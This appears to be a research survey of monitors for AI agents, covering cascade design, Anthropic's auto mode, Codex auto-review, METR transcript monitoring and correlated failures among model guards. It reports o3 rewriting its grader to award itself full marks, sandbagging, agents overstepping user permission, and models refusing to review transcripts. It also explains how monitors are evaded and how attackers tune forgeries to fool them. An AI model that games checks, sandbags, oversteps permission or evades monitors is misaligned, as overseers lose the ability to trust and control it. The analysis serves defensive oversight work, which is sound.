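A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a session, so having a powerful model examine each one would be slow and expensive. Developers often use a cascade instead, in which a cheap check settles the easy cases and passes the rest to a better one. Watcher Live uses a cascade that starts with fixed rules, followed by a cheap model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and then a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.7. The stronger model receives more of the session, along with the cheap model's assessment and any recent decisions by the user. If the stronger model's score reaches the threshold, Watcher either blocks the action and explains why to the agent, or asks the user. Apollo says that Watcher blocks fewer than one action in a thousand in everyday use.

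A two-stage cascade only stops an action if both stages object to it. Let s₁ be the share of bad actions that the cheap stage passes on, and s₂ the share of those that the stronger stage then stops. The miss rate of the whole cascade is:

1 − s₁s₂

So the cascade misses at least as many bad actions as its first stage does, however good the stronger model is. Developers therefore tune the first stage to be overcautious.

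Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code replaces the user's approval with a model's. Fixed rules first allow actions such as reading files and editing them inside the project. Most other actions go to a model that gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block if in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the same model reviews the action again, this time reasoning in writing. In Anthropic's tests, the quick verdict alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and missed 6.6% of overeager actions. With the second review, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.4%, but the miss rate rose to 17%. The second review therefore removed about 95% of the false alarms but also released roughly one in nine of the overeager actions that the quick verdict had caught.

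Apollo reports better figures for Watcher Live. Watcher Live caught 92.9% of actions with a severity of 8 or more, including all the 9s and 10s, and blocked no actions with a severity of 3 or less. But the failures were synthetic, and Apollo chose its models and thresholds to do well on these same evaluations. Neither figure covers severities from 4 to 7, where the difficult judgements are. The true false-alarm rate may also be above zero. The test contained 1,965 tool calls, and even if all of them had been harmless, a true rate of 0.15% could have produced no false alarms.

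### What a monitor should read

Anthropic's approval model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds what the agent writes about its own actions because the agent might argue that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and the monitor might believe it. It also withholds the results that tools return, because planted instructions enter through them, and Ray's experiment with a forged administrator's note showed how easily such text can mislead a judge. When Anthropic tried withholding the user's messages too, the monitor missed fewer bad actions than any other version, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

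If the invoice agent had a monitor of this design, the monitor would receive the clerk's request to pay today's invoice from Hansen and the proposed call pay(new account, 18,400). The hidden sentence about a telephone confirmation could not influence the monitor, but the monitor also could not detect that the sender's address was one letter off. Without access to the supplier file, it could not detect that the account was new either. The same applies to the false pressure report, since the sensor readings are tool results. Anthropic accepts this kind of limitation. If an agent names a job that the user never mentioned, Anthropic's monitor can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

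Apollo's findings partly differ from Anthropic's. In Apollo's tests, monitors almost always did better when they saw more of the session, and removing the agent's messages made them worse. Removing tool results did little damage and saved a lot of money. Anthropic found that restoring the agent's messages and tool results made its monitor worse at catching overeager actions. The choice of test cases may explain the disagreement. Anthropic used sessions in which an agent had really overstepped, and such an agent may well have written a justification. Apollo inserted its failures into recordings of other sessions, where the surrounding messages were not written to defend them. A company that expects its agent to be well-meaning but overconfident has some reason to follow Anthropic and withhold the agent's messages and tool results from the monitor.

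### Error rates for automatic approval

Laboratories introduced automatic approval because people had stopped reading the requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and swapped one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. According to the published counts, the testers caught only six commands that auto mode would have allowed. Developers might be more careful at work, because the testers were in an artificial environment and had none of their own data to lose, but an approve button evidently provides much less protection than it appears to.

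The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 overeager actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, auto mode missed 5.7%. Anthropic examined the overeager actions that got through and found that the monitor had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but every change did more harm than good.

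OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) present it in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* as a safer default than giving the agent full access. Codex works in a sandbox and sends a request to a separate reviewer when it needs to do something outside it. The reviewer is also a Codex agent, but with a narrower job, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. If the reviewer refuses, OpenAI instructs the main agent to find a substantially safer approach or ask the user.

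According to Vaughan (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, OpenAI reports that the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections in its tests. It approved 99.1% of the requests it received, but this figure doesn't measure accuracy. If nearly all requests are harmless, a good reviewer will have about the same approval rate as one that never refuses anything. The 90.3% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's results because the two companies used different cases.

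*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation of auto mode, found much worse results. It used tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the limits of the request were deliberately ambiguous, such as which branches to delete. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions. By the published rates, 51 of the misses never reached the approval model. A large part of the problem was a fixed rule that allows file edits inside a project without checking their purpose. An agent that can't delete something with a command may be able to get the same effect by editing a file. The model also missed 70% of the unauthorised actions that did reach it.

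Sistla and colleagues' comparison with Tether adds another estimate for auto mode, so there are now five, and they differ enormously:

| Test of auto mode | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks (Anthropic) | 5.7% | not measured |
| Recorded attacks (Sistla and colleagues) | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Dangerous commands, also shown to paid testers (Anthropic) | 11% | not measured |
| Real overeager actions (Anthropic) | 17% | 0.4%, on ordinary work |
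| Deliberately ambiguous requests (*Measuring the Permission Gate*) | 81% | 19.8% |

The underlying model may have changed between some of these tests, but differences between the test cases probably explain most of the spread in results. Auto mode does well when an action is plainly dangerous and badly when the decision depends on how far the user's permission extends. Chetan Arora, who works on cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". The ambiguous tasks had no predefined boundary, so the people and the model that labelled the results had to decide where it lay, and another group might have decided differently.

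Anthropic warns that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high, and some of its customers take extra precautions in such cases. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), which Anthropic published to promote the feature, an engineer at the software company Gusto says he checks every call himself when an agent works on live systems. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use a fixed rule to ban the most dangerous deletions.

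### Testing monitors on METR's transcripts

Companies also use monitors to search records of finished work for misbehaviour. In October 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had people label transcripts from models attempting its tests, then measured how well other models could identify the same cases. Hall and Thompson repeated this a year later with two of METR's original models and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

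The experiments covered two kinds of misbehaviour, reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means trying to cheat on a test instead of doing the task. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program to solve a contest problem. It found that it could alter the function that graded its work, and changed it to award full marks every time. Sandbagging means that a model hides what it can do, for example to avoid restrictions on models with dangerous skills.

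At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Every monitor recognised the o3 case, in which the model had described its trick in its written reasoning. Researchers produced most of the sandbagging by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing those instructions out of its reasoning. This makes the labels reliable, but a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might leave different traces, so the 80% figure may not hold for real sandbagging.

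Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they wanted to stay close to METR's original. If a monitor refused to review a payment, the payment system would have to hold it, just as it would if a fixed check crashed.

### Ten bad transcripts in 100,000

Outside a test, serious misbehaviour is likely to be rare, so false alarms overwhelm reviewers as they did with the forged payments, but on a larger scale. Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts, of which ten contain serious misbehaviour, and its monitor catches 80% of bad transcripts with a 5% false-alarm rate. It will flag eight of the bad transcripts and miss two, and it will also flag 5% of the other 99,990, or about 5,000. Only one flagged transcript in 626 is bad. If a person needs ten minutes for each, checking them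 all takes 835 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

In general, if π is the share of transcripts that are bad, s is the share of bad ones that the monitor catches and f is its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

When π is tiny, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on f. Catching all ten bad transcripts instead of eight would raise that share only from one in 626 to one in 501. If the monitor still caught eight, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008% for half of its flags to be correct. Confirming a rate that low would require testing the monitor on more than 37,000 harmless transcripts without a single false alarm.

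Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested aren't suitable where it is important to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second claim needs a qualification. To estimate how common it is, one has to subtract the expected false alarms from the share of transcripts that the monitor flags, q:

π = (q − f) / (s − f)

If a tenth of the transcripts are bad, the monitor flags 12.5% of them all, and the formula correctly gives 10%. A small error in the assumed false-alarm rate hardly changes that estimate. But with ten bad transcripts in 100,000, nearly all the flags are false alarms. If the real false-alarm rate is 4.9% and the company believes it is 5%, the formula gives a negative number of bad transcripts. So this method works for common misbehaviour, such as agents cutting corners on tests, but can't measure the rare kind that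 worries people most.

Scores partly solve this problem, because reviewers can start with the highest-scoring sessions and stop when they run out of time. This helps if the monitor reliably ranks the worst cases at the top. In Apollo's comparison of 16 models, the best one ranked sessions in much the same order as the reference scores, with a correlation of 0.90. But only 45 of the 2,904 sessions had a reference score of 10, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well the models rank the worst cases.

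A false alarm may do much less harm when a monitor checks actions as they happen. When auto mode blocks a harmless action, the agent gets an explanation and usually finds another way. Even so, at a rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 250 calls needing a check will run into one false alarm on average. Too many interruptions lead people to switch a guard off. When OpenAI trained a model to review code, it let the model miss somewhat more errors in return for fewer false alarms, on the grounds that people bypass a defence that raises too many of them.

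### Asking the same question five times

A monitor can give different verdicts on the same case, which most of these error rates do not account for. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, asked three models to judge each of 150 proposed computer operations five times. All three were told to require explicit approval before anything dangerous. Jing set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to zero. Even so, all five verdicts agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

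An invoice monitor this inconsistent might hold a payment on Monday and release an identical one on Tuesday. Jing points out that the variation also makes a single test run a poor measure of a monitor. Apollo found that larger and newer models varied less when they scored a session repeatedly, so a detailed scale and a good model may reduce the problem. Jing's software also couldn't interpret 85 of the 2,249 completed answers, so those calls produced no usable verdict.

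The models also differed in how they used the three possible answers, "execute", "ask" and "refuse". GPT-6 Astra never refused and treated the words "please execute this" as permission. Jing reports that it let through every dangerous case, but counts "ask" as permission because an agent working without supervision might answer its own question. At a company where a clerk answers, some of those operations would have waited for the clerk. The other two models asked for confirmation of many harmless operations, Claude Opus 5 in 28.0% of its answers on harmless cases and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 62.7%.

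Jing compared the models with a guard based on 17 fixed rules. The rules never refused a legitimate operation, but they let through 30.8% of the attempts to disguise a forbidden one. Adding a sandbox lowered the estimate to 7.7%, but the sandbox also stopped 6 of 54 legitimate operations. If "ask" counts as permission, the models let through between 90% and 100% of the attempts to disguise a forbidden operation. These figures are only roughly comparable, because Jing tested the rules on all 313 cases in the benchmark but the models on only a sample. The models also had only a general instruction, without the detailed criteria that Apollo and Anthropic give their monitors.

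Jing argues that rules and models can each catch what the other misses. A model may detect a forbidden command whose unfamiliar wording gets it past a rule, while a rule is unaffected by language that sounds like authorisation, which may mislead a model. This is plausible, since the two clearly fail for different reasons, but Jing didn't test them together. The results also don't show the models catching many of the attempts that the rules missed, since on Jing's count the models let nearly everything through.

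A failure in the rule-based guard was easier to fix than one in Anthropic's model monitor. The experiment's attacks revealed four programming errors in the guard. One let an agent reuse an old approval, and the guard blocked only 77.8% of attacks on its approvals. After Jing made each approval valid for a single use, the guard blocked all of these attacks. Anthropic also knows why its monitor misses overeager actions, but it hasn't found a prompt change that reliably fixes the problem.

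### Whether agents will remain monitorable

All these results depend on the agents as well as the monitors. The UK's AI Security Institute has been testing new models before release to find out how monitorable they are, meaning how easily others can catch them doing something undesirable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute had warned in May 2026 that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless someone intervened.

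Many monitors rely on the agent's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to this reasoning outperformed those given only the agent's actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. It described the leading models as generally but not perfectly monitorable, and cautioned that changes in training or further scaling could undo this. In the o3 case, the model wrote down exactly what it was doing and why, which shows how much a monitor can gain from the reasoning.

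Anthropic's approval model doesn't read the agent's reasoning, so it would be less affected if that reasoning became less informative. It still needs a complete record of what the agent does. According to The Indian Express, METR lists several ways a monitor that checks individual actions can fail. An action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, or escape detection, and a human reviewer may wrongly clear an action the monitor flagged. A better model would mainly help with detection. The other failures call for clearer criteria, more complete records and more careful reviewers.

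Apollo expects Watcher to improve automatically as the models behind it get better at judging. That may be right, but the same advances also produce the agents, and the institute's results suggest that agents are becoming harder to oversee. A published miss rate doesn't show which effect will be stronger. A company that gives its invoice agent a newer model therefore has to test its monitor again, even if the monitor hasn't changed, but it doesn't have to retest the account rule.

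## Whether similar models make the same mistakes

A company can catch more forged invoices by adding a second monitor, but how many more depends on whether the two monitors miss the same ones. If each misses one forgery in ten and their misses are unrelated, only one in a hundred will get past both. Two language models that learned from much the same text, by similar methods, may well overlook the same forgeries, in which case more than one in a hundred would get through.

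### The arithmetic of a second guard

Let p be the share of bad actions that each guard misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the guards always miss the same cases. The share of bad actions that both miss is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

To see where the second term comes from, score each guard 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The standard deviation of such a score is √(p(1 − p)). The joint miss rate is the average product of the two scores, and it exceeds p² by ρ times the product of the two standard deviations. With a miss rate of 10% for each guard, the results are:

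| Correlation ρ | Both guards miss | Share of the first guard's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second guard misses 55% of the forgeries that got past the first, although it misses only 10% of forgeries overall. A company that receives ten forged invoices a year would pay about one every two years, instead of the one every ten years it had expected.

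Guards can fail together even if they have no common origin. Suppose nine forgeries in ten are crude and the tenth is perfect. Any competent guard catches the crude ones and misses the perfect one, so the correlation ρ between any two such guards' failures is 1. A measured correlation therefore shows that guards fail on the same cases but doesn't explain why.

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate programmers write several versions from one specification and letting the versions vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, tested the idea. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and Knight and Leveson ran every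 version on a million random inputs. Most versions failed on fewer than one input in a thousand, but at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. This was far more often than would be expected if the versions failed independently, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence. They concluded that the combined program may be much less reliable than multiplying the failure rates of the versions suggests, but not that extra versions are useless.

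### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Many language models learn from overlapping collections of text, whereas the students had separate educations. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published results of two leaderboards to compare the mistakes of 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models on another 14,042. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

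On the smaller leaderboard, every question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Real pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Almost every pair agreed more often than chance.

These percentages can't be used as ρ in the formula because they cover only questions that both models got wrong, and don't show how often that happens. Also, a guard can be wrong about a bad payment only by allowing it, so two guards that both get it wrong always "agree". The 60% is evidence that models share misconceptions, so they would probably miss the same bad actions too, though it doesn't prove this.

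A hiring simulation in the same study is closer to a guard's yes-or-no decision. Each of 20 simulated firms used a different language model to score applicants' résumés, then interviewed the top quarter of its list. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so not all of the overlap was error, but the 20 models' judgments clearly weren't independent.

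### Company, ability and style of writing

The obvious way to get a more independent monitor is to buy it from another company. The benefit of doing so differed between the two leaderboards. On the larger one, which covers open models, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and that a shared base architecture added 7.6 points. On the smaller one, being from the same company added only 2.2 points.

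In the study's regression for the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two average models. On the larger leaderboard, the increase was about 5 points. A company that buys the two most accurate models may therefore lose some of the independence it gained by using two suppliers.

Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions on the smaller leaderboard, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two.

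Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For two guards that give yes-or-no verdicts on a set of bad actions and have equal miss rates, κ equals ρ. The study applied κ to multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't provide a value for guards, but it found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

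Part of this trend may come from the questions, because those that strong models still get wrong are likely to be misleading or to have an error in the answer key. Either problem would cause good models to be marked wrong together. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, which is that such measures treat all wrong answers alike even though some are nearly right and better models would tend to choose those.

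*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from a different kind of task. The researchers asked seven models to choose trades in 64 market scenarios. For each model, they removed the part of its trading that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then measured how strongly the remainders were correlated between each pair of models. More capable pairs were more correlated. Whether the two models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference. They also report that two capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

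The finding about ability fits the leaderboard results, but there is little evidence for the finding about companies. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so a test with seven of them contains only three same-company pairs out of 21. With so few pairs, the test could easily miss a sizeable company effect. The 21 pairs also reuse the same seven models, so they provide less information than 21 independent observations would.

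Ross and colleagues also work out what happens when someone keeps adding models. If N models have errors of variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second stays the same. In the trading test, a single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging more models could not bring the variance below 0.010. A committee of monitors that averages its members' risk scores is limited in the same way. At that level of correlation, a fifth or sixth member would add very little.

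A buyer who can't rely on the company's name needs another way to tell which models fail separately. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose comparing how models write. They had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times each, and ran the answers through a file compressor. With C(x) for the compressed length of text x, and xy for two texts joined together, the distance between them is:

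(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

If two texts share many patterns, the second adds little to the compressed file, so the distance between them is small. But the distance can also be small because the texts use the same characters equally often. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of each text, measured the distance again, and removed the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts predicted. Without this correction, pairs that were further apart shared slightly more mistakes, the opposite of what the researchers were looking for.

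They then compared the corrected distances with the models' mistakes on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they took the cases where at least one was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer, corrected for chance. This measure of shared failure fell from 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike to 0.086 among those that wrote most differently. It barely changed when they sorted the pairs by how similar their answers were in meaning, with 0.141 at one end and 0.139 at the other.

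After allowing for ability and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation between distance and shared failure was −0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks. The method could help a company narrow down candidates, but it is far too weak to certify that two monitors are independent. Tieman and Markou didn't compare it with simply choosing models from different companies, and they leave open whether a pair chosen this way would work better together.

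### Judges that pass their own mistakes

A monitor usually receives the agent's answer and decides whether to accept it, rather than answering the same question itself. Earlier studies found that language models rate their own output higher than other models' output, a tendency known as self-preference. This preference extends to output from related models, and even from unrelated models that make similar mistakes.

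Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without giving them the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, and this remained true after the researchers allowed for each model's accuracy.

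Shared errors alone are enough to make a judge favour models similar to itself, though it may also recognise and reward its own style. Kim and colleagues simulated judges by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. It overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

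If that is the main mechanism, hiding the agent's identity from its monitor won't help much. When an invoice agent accepts a supplier's story about changing banks, its monitor may accept the story for the same reasons. Shared errors can also distort tests of a monitor. When a model supplies the reference verdicts, as in Apollo Research's comparison of severity scores, a monitor that makes the same mistakes as that model may look better than it is. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of model and judge against verified answers.

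### A reviewer from another company

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) argues that supervising models can inherit the biases of the agents they supervise, so oversight should draw on different kinds of signal, but it includes no experiment. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) comes closer to testing this claim.

Wang studied agents that write a plan, review it and then revise it. In the main experiments, an attacker inserts a harmful step into the plan and puts it back after every revision. The five agent frameworks Wang examined treat the review as advice, so an agent can identify the harmful step and carry it out anyway. Wang changed this so that a warning stops the agent, and compared four defences in 338 runs with three models. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

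| Defence | All runs | GPT-5.5 as agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 as agent | Claude Opus 4.7 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own model reviews the plan | 4.5% | 0% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Another company's model reviews the plan | 10.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| The agent starts again after a warning | 5.3% | 0% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Comparison with a clean plan, plus the agent's own review | 1.1% | 0% | 3.1% | 0% |

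The comparison in the last row is a structural check that measures how much a plan differs from one made without an attack. It stops the agent if more than 60% of the two plans' combined content appears in only one of them.

Wang concludes that a second company's model gives no independent signal, and attributes this to shared safety training. According to Wang, AI companies test their models against similar attacks and train them on similar human judgements, so the models learn to refuse and overlook the same things. They would then all miss a harmful step that looks like an ordinary part of the task.

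That may be true, but the experiment doesn't establish it. All the failures under cross-company review occurred when a Claude model reviewed GPT-5.5's plans. When GPT-5.5 reviewed the plans of both Claude models, no attack succeeded, which was a better result for Claude Opus than reviewing its own plans. If the two companies' models had the same blind spot, GPT-5.5 should have missed some of those attacks too. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5.5 was the better reviewer, since it also stopped every attack when reviewing its own plans.

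To show a shared blind spot, Wang would have had to give both reviewers the same plans and count the attacks that both missed. The samples are also small. Each combination of defence and agent had about 28 runs, so 33.3% amounts to around nine successful attacks. The result is a good reason not to assume that a second company's model will automatically be a better reviewer, but it provides little evidence about the value of ρ.

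The structural check did best against these attacks, which supports using a second guard of a different kind. But that defence also included the agent's own review, so a guard built on the same model contributed to the best result in the table. An attacker who set out to beat this combined defence, and could try eight versions of each attack, got past it 56% to 60% of the time, usually with the first version.

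### What a correlated guard still catches

A second guard catches a share (1 − ρ)(1 − p) of what the first one misses, where p is each guard's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the second guard catches 45% and cuts the company's losses by nearly half. It would catch 90% if the misses were uncorrelated. For a payment of 18,400 euros, the smaller reduction still easily justifies the cost of a second model call, as long as the extra false alarms are tolerable.

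In another of Wang's experiments, models were highly effective at guarding themselves. Five commercial models worked on 50 tasks with a harmful step inserted into their plans. Between 26% and 58% of the attacks succeeded when the model's own review was only advisory, but no more than 2% did when a warning stopped the agent. The reviews also stopped 4 of 250 harmless runs (1.6%). A model that follows a harmful plan during a task may well identify it as unsafe when asked directly.

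In these runs, however, the attacker had written the harmful step, so the reviewer had to spot a step that came from outside. A model probably has more trouble finding a flaw in its own reasoning. The results also didn't hold for every model. Of the attacks adapted from AgentDojo, 47% still succeeded against Grok-4, largely because its reviews contained no clear verdict for the software to act on. Ten open models reviewed harmful steps that they had worded themselves. On the wordings meant to be hardest to detect, the miss rate ranged from 16% for Gemma-3-12B to 99% for R1-Llama-70B. According to Wang, R1-Llama-70B was the best planner of the ten.

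A shared background might even be an advantage. A monitor from the agent's own developer may more easily detect unusual behavior because it is familiar with how the agent uses its tools and abbreviates its notes. Developers often use their own models to monitor their agents. For example, the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex is a Codex agent, and OpenAI has used GPT-5.6 Sol to review other OpenAI agents. But there is little direct evidence that a shared background helps, and in Wang's comparison, GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's plans as successfully as its own.

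There is better evidence that a capable reviewer can be worth some loss of independence. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms made the best hires when each used a recent model from one of five companies, even though those models were more correlated than randomly selected ones. Of the arrangements that used language models, having every firm use the same one produced the worst hires.

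The formula leads to a similar trade-off. Suppose the first guard misses 10% of forgeries. If a second guard also misses 10%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first guard's, 5.5% of forgeries get past both. A fully independent second guard that misses 60% does slightly worse, leaving 6%, but one that misses 30% leaves only 3%. A modest check that fails independently can therefore be more useful than another excellent monitor of the same class, but independence alone doesn't make a poor check worth having.

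### From quizzes and markets to payments

Most of these correlations come from exam questions, where both models answer the same question with the same information. An agent and its monitor have different jobs. For example, the agent may be trying to get an invoice paid while the monitor checks for fraud, and the monitor may also have the supplier file. Their mistakes could therefore be less correlated than the exam results suggest.

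Attackers, by contrast, can make the monitors' mistakes more correlated. A thief can try out e-mails on one monitor and send only those that get through, whereas exam questions aren't rewritten until they fool a particular model. If the company's second monitor is similar, many of those e-mails will get past it too. The company's risk therefore depends on the correlation on the messages that thieves actually send, which may be much higher than on a random sample of forgeries.

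In one experiment in the trading study, Ross and colleagues tested the effect of misleading text. They filled simulated markets with copies of a single model, using three models in turn. With neutral news, every trade moved the price towards the asset's true value. The researchers then gave the traders eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets made up entirely of language models, prices ended five to seven times further from the true value than in a market of random traders.

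All three models followed the misleading comments to some extent, so the text itself was a common cause of failure. A forged e-mail could likewise mislead two monitors that both read it, even if different developers made them. But a simulated market with one asset is very different from an accounts department, and Ross and colleagues call it an open question whether their results apply elsewhere.

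None of these studies measured how often two monitors miss the same bad payment. A company can estimate this for its own monitors by running both on the same set of known forgeries. Suppose it has 200, each monitor misses 20, and 11 of those are the same. The joint miss rate is 5.5%, and rearranging the formula gives:

ρ = (0.055 − 0.1²) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

If the two monitors made mistakes independently, we would expect only two joint misses. With better monitors, the company would need many more forgeries, because two independent monitors that each miss 1% would both miss only one case in 10,000 on average. Some of the forgeries should also come from people trying to fool both monitors, since ordinary examples won't show how the two fail under attack.

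The same test should include the account rule. It never reads the e-mail, and the payments it wrongly allows, such as duplicate bills, may be easy for a monitor to catch. If each guard tends to catch what the other misses, ρ is negative, and the two together miss fewer bad payments than they would if their misses were independent.

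## How to combine several guards

A company that runs several guards needs a rule for combining their verdicts. If every guard must approve a payment, one mistaken guard can delay an honest supplier's payment, but if one approval is enough, a thief only has to fool the weakest guard. Many designs take a majority vote or average the guards' scores, but both methods ignore where each guard gets its information.

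*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tested such rules on payment approval. It is unusually relevant here because its monitors check the same kind of payment that the invoice agent makes.

### Safe rules and live rules

Zanolini calls a rule safe if it never executes a bad action and live if it never blocks a good one. It is easy to achieve either property alone, but harder to achieve both while an attacker is fooling some of the monitors.

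The designer first has to list the sets of monitors that an attacker could fool together. Computer scientists call this list a fail-prone system, and since the 1990s they have used such lists to design groups of computers that must keep working when some of them fail. If three monitors all read the invoice e-mail, one forged e-mail may fool all three, so they go on the list as a set. Writing only "up to three monitors may fail" doesn't record which three could fail together.

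### Nine monitors on a grid

Suppose a company uses three families of models and three evidence sources: the invoice e-mail, the supplier file and the supplier's web portal. It runs nine monitors, one for each combination of family and source. An attacker can fool one whole family, using text that works on all models of that family, and can also forge one source, which misleads every monitor that reads it. A thief who fools family A and forges the invoice gets these results:

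| | Invoice e-mail | Supplier file | Supplier's portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Family A** | fooled | fooled | fooled |
| **Family B** | fooled | correct | correct |
| **Family C** | fooled | correct | correct |

Five of the nine monitors approve the fraudulent payment, so it passes a majority vote. Blocking it would require a threshold of at least six approvals. But an attacker can use the same means to make five monitors reject a genuine payment, which leaves only four approvals. That payment would go through only if the threshold were four or lower, so no threshold is both safe (blocks the fraud) and live (lets the genuine payment through).

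Giving some monitors more weight doesn't help. Let the weights add up to 1. There are nine possible attacks, one for each pair of family and source, and each monitor is fooled in five of them. The average attack therefore controls 5/9 of the total weight, and at least one attack controls that much or more. If the strongest attack controls a share w, then:

- to be safe, the rule needs a threshold above w
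- to be live, it needs a threshold of at most 1 − w

Since w is at least 5/9, 1 − w is at most 4/9, and no threshold meets both conditions.

A rule that considers which monitors approve can succeed. It refuses the payment if one family and one source together account for all the approvers, and otherwise pays. They do account for the five fooled monitors in the table, so the rule refuses the fraud. When the same five reject a genuine payment, the four approvers are the monitors from families B and C that read the supplier file and the portal. No single family and source can account for all four, so at least one of them must be right, and the rule pays on four approvals even though it refused the fraud with five.

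This works whenever no two sets on the list together contain every monitor. If two sets did, the company could receive the same verdicts for a good payment and a bad one, and no rule could decide both correctly. This would happen if the monitors in the first set were fooled into rejecting the good payment, and every monitor outside that set were fooled into approving the bad one.

Voting works better with four families and four sources. The same kind of attack then fools only seven of the sixteen monitors, so a majority vote is both safe and live.

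### What happened with twelve monitors

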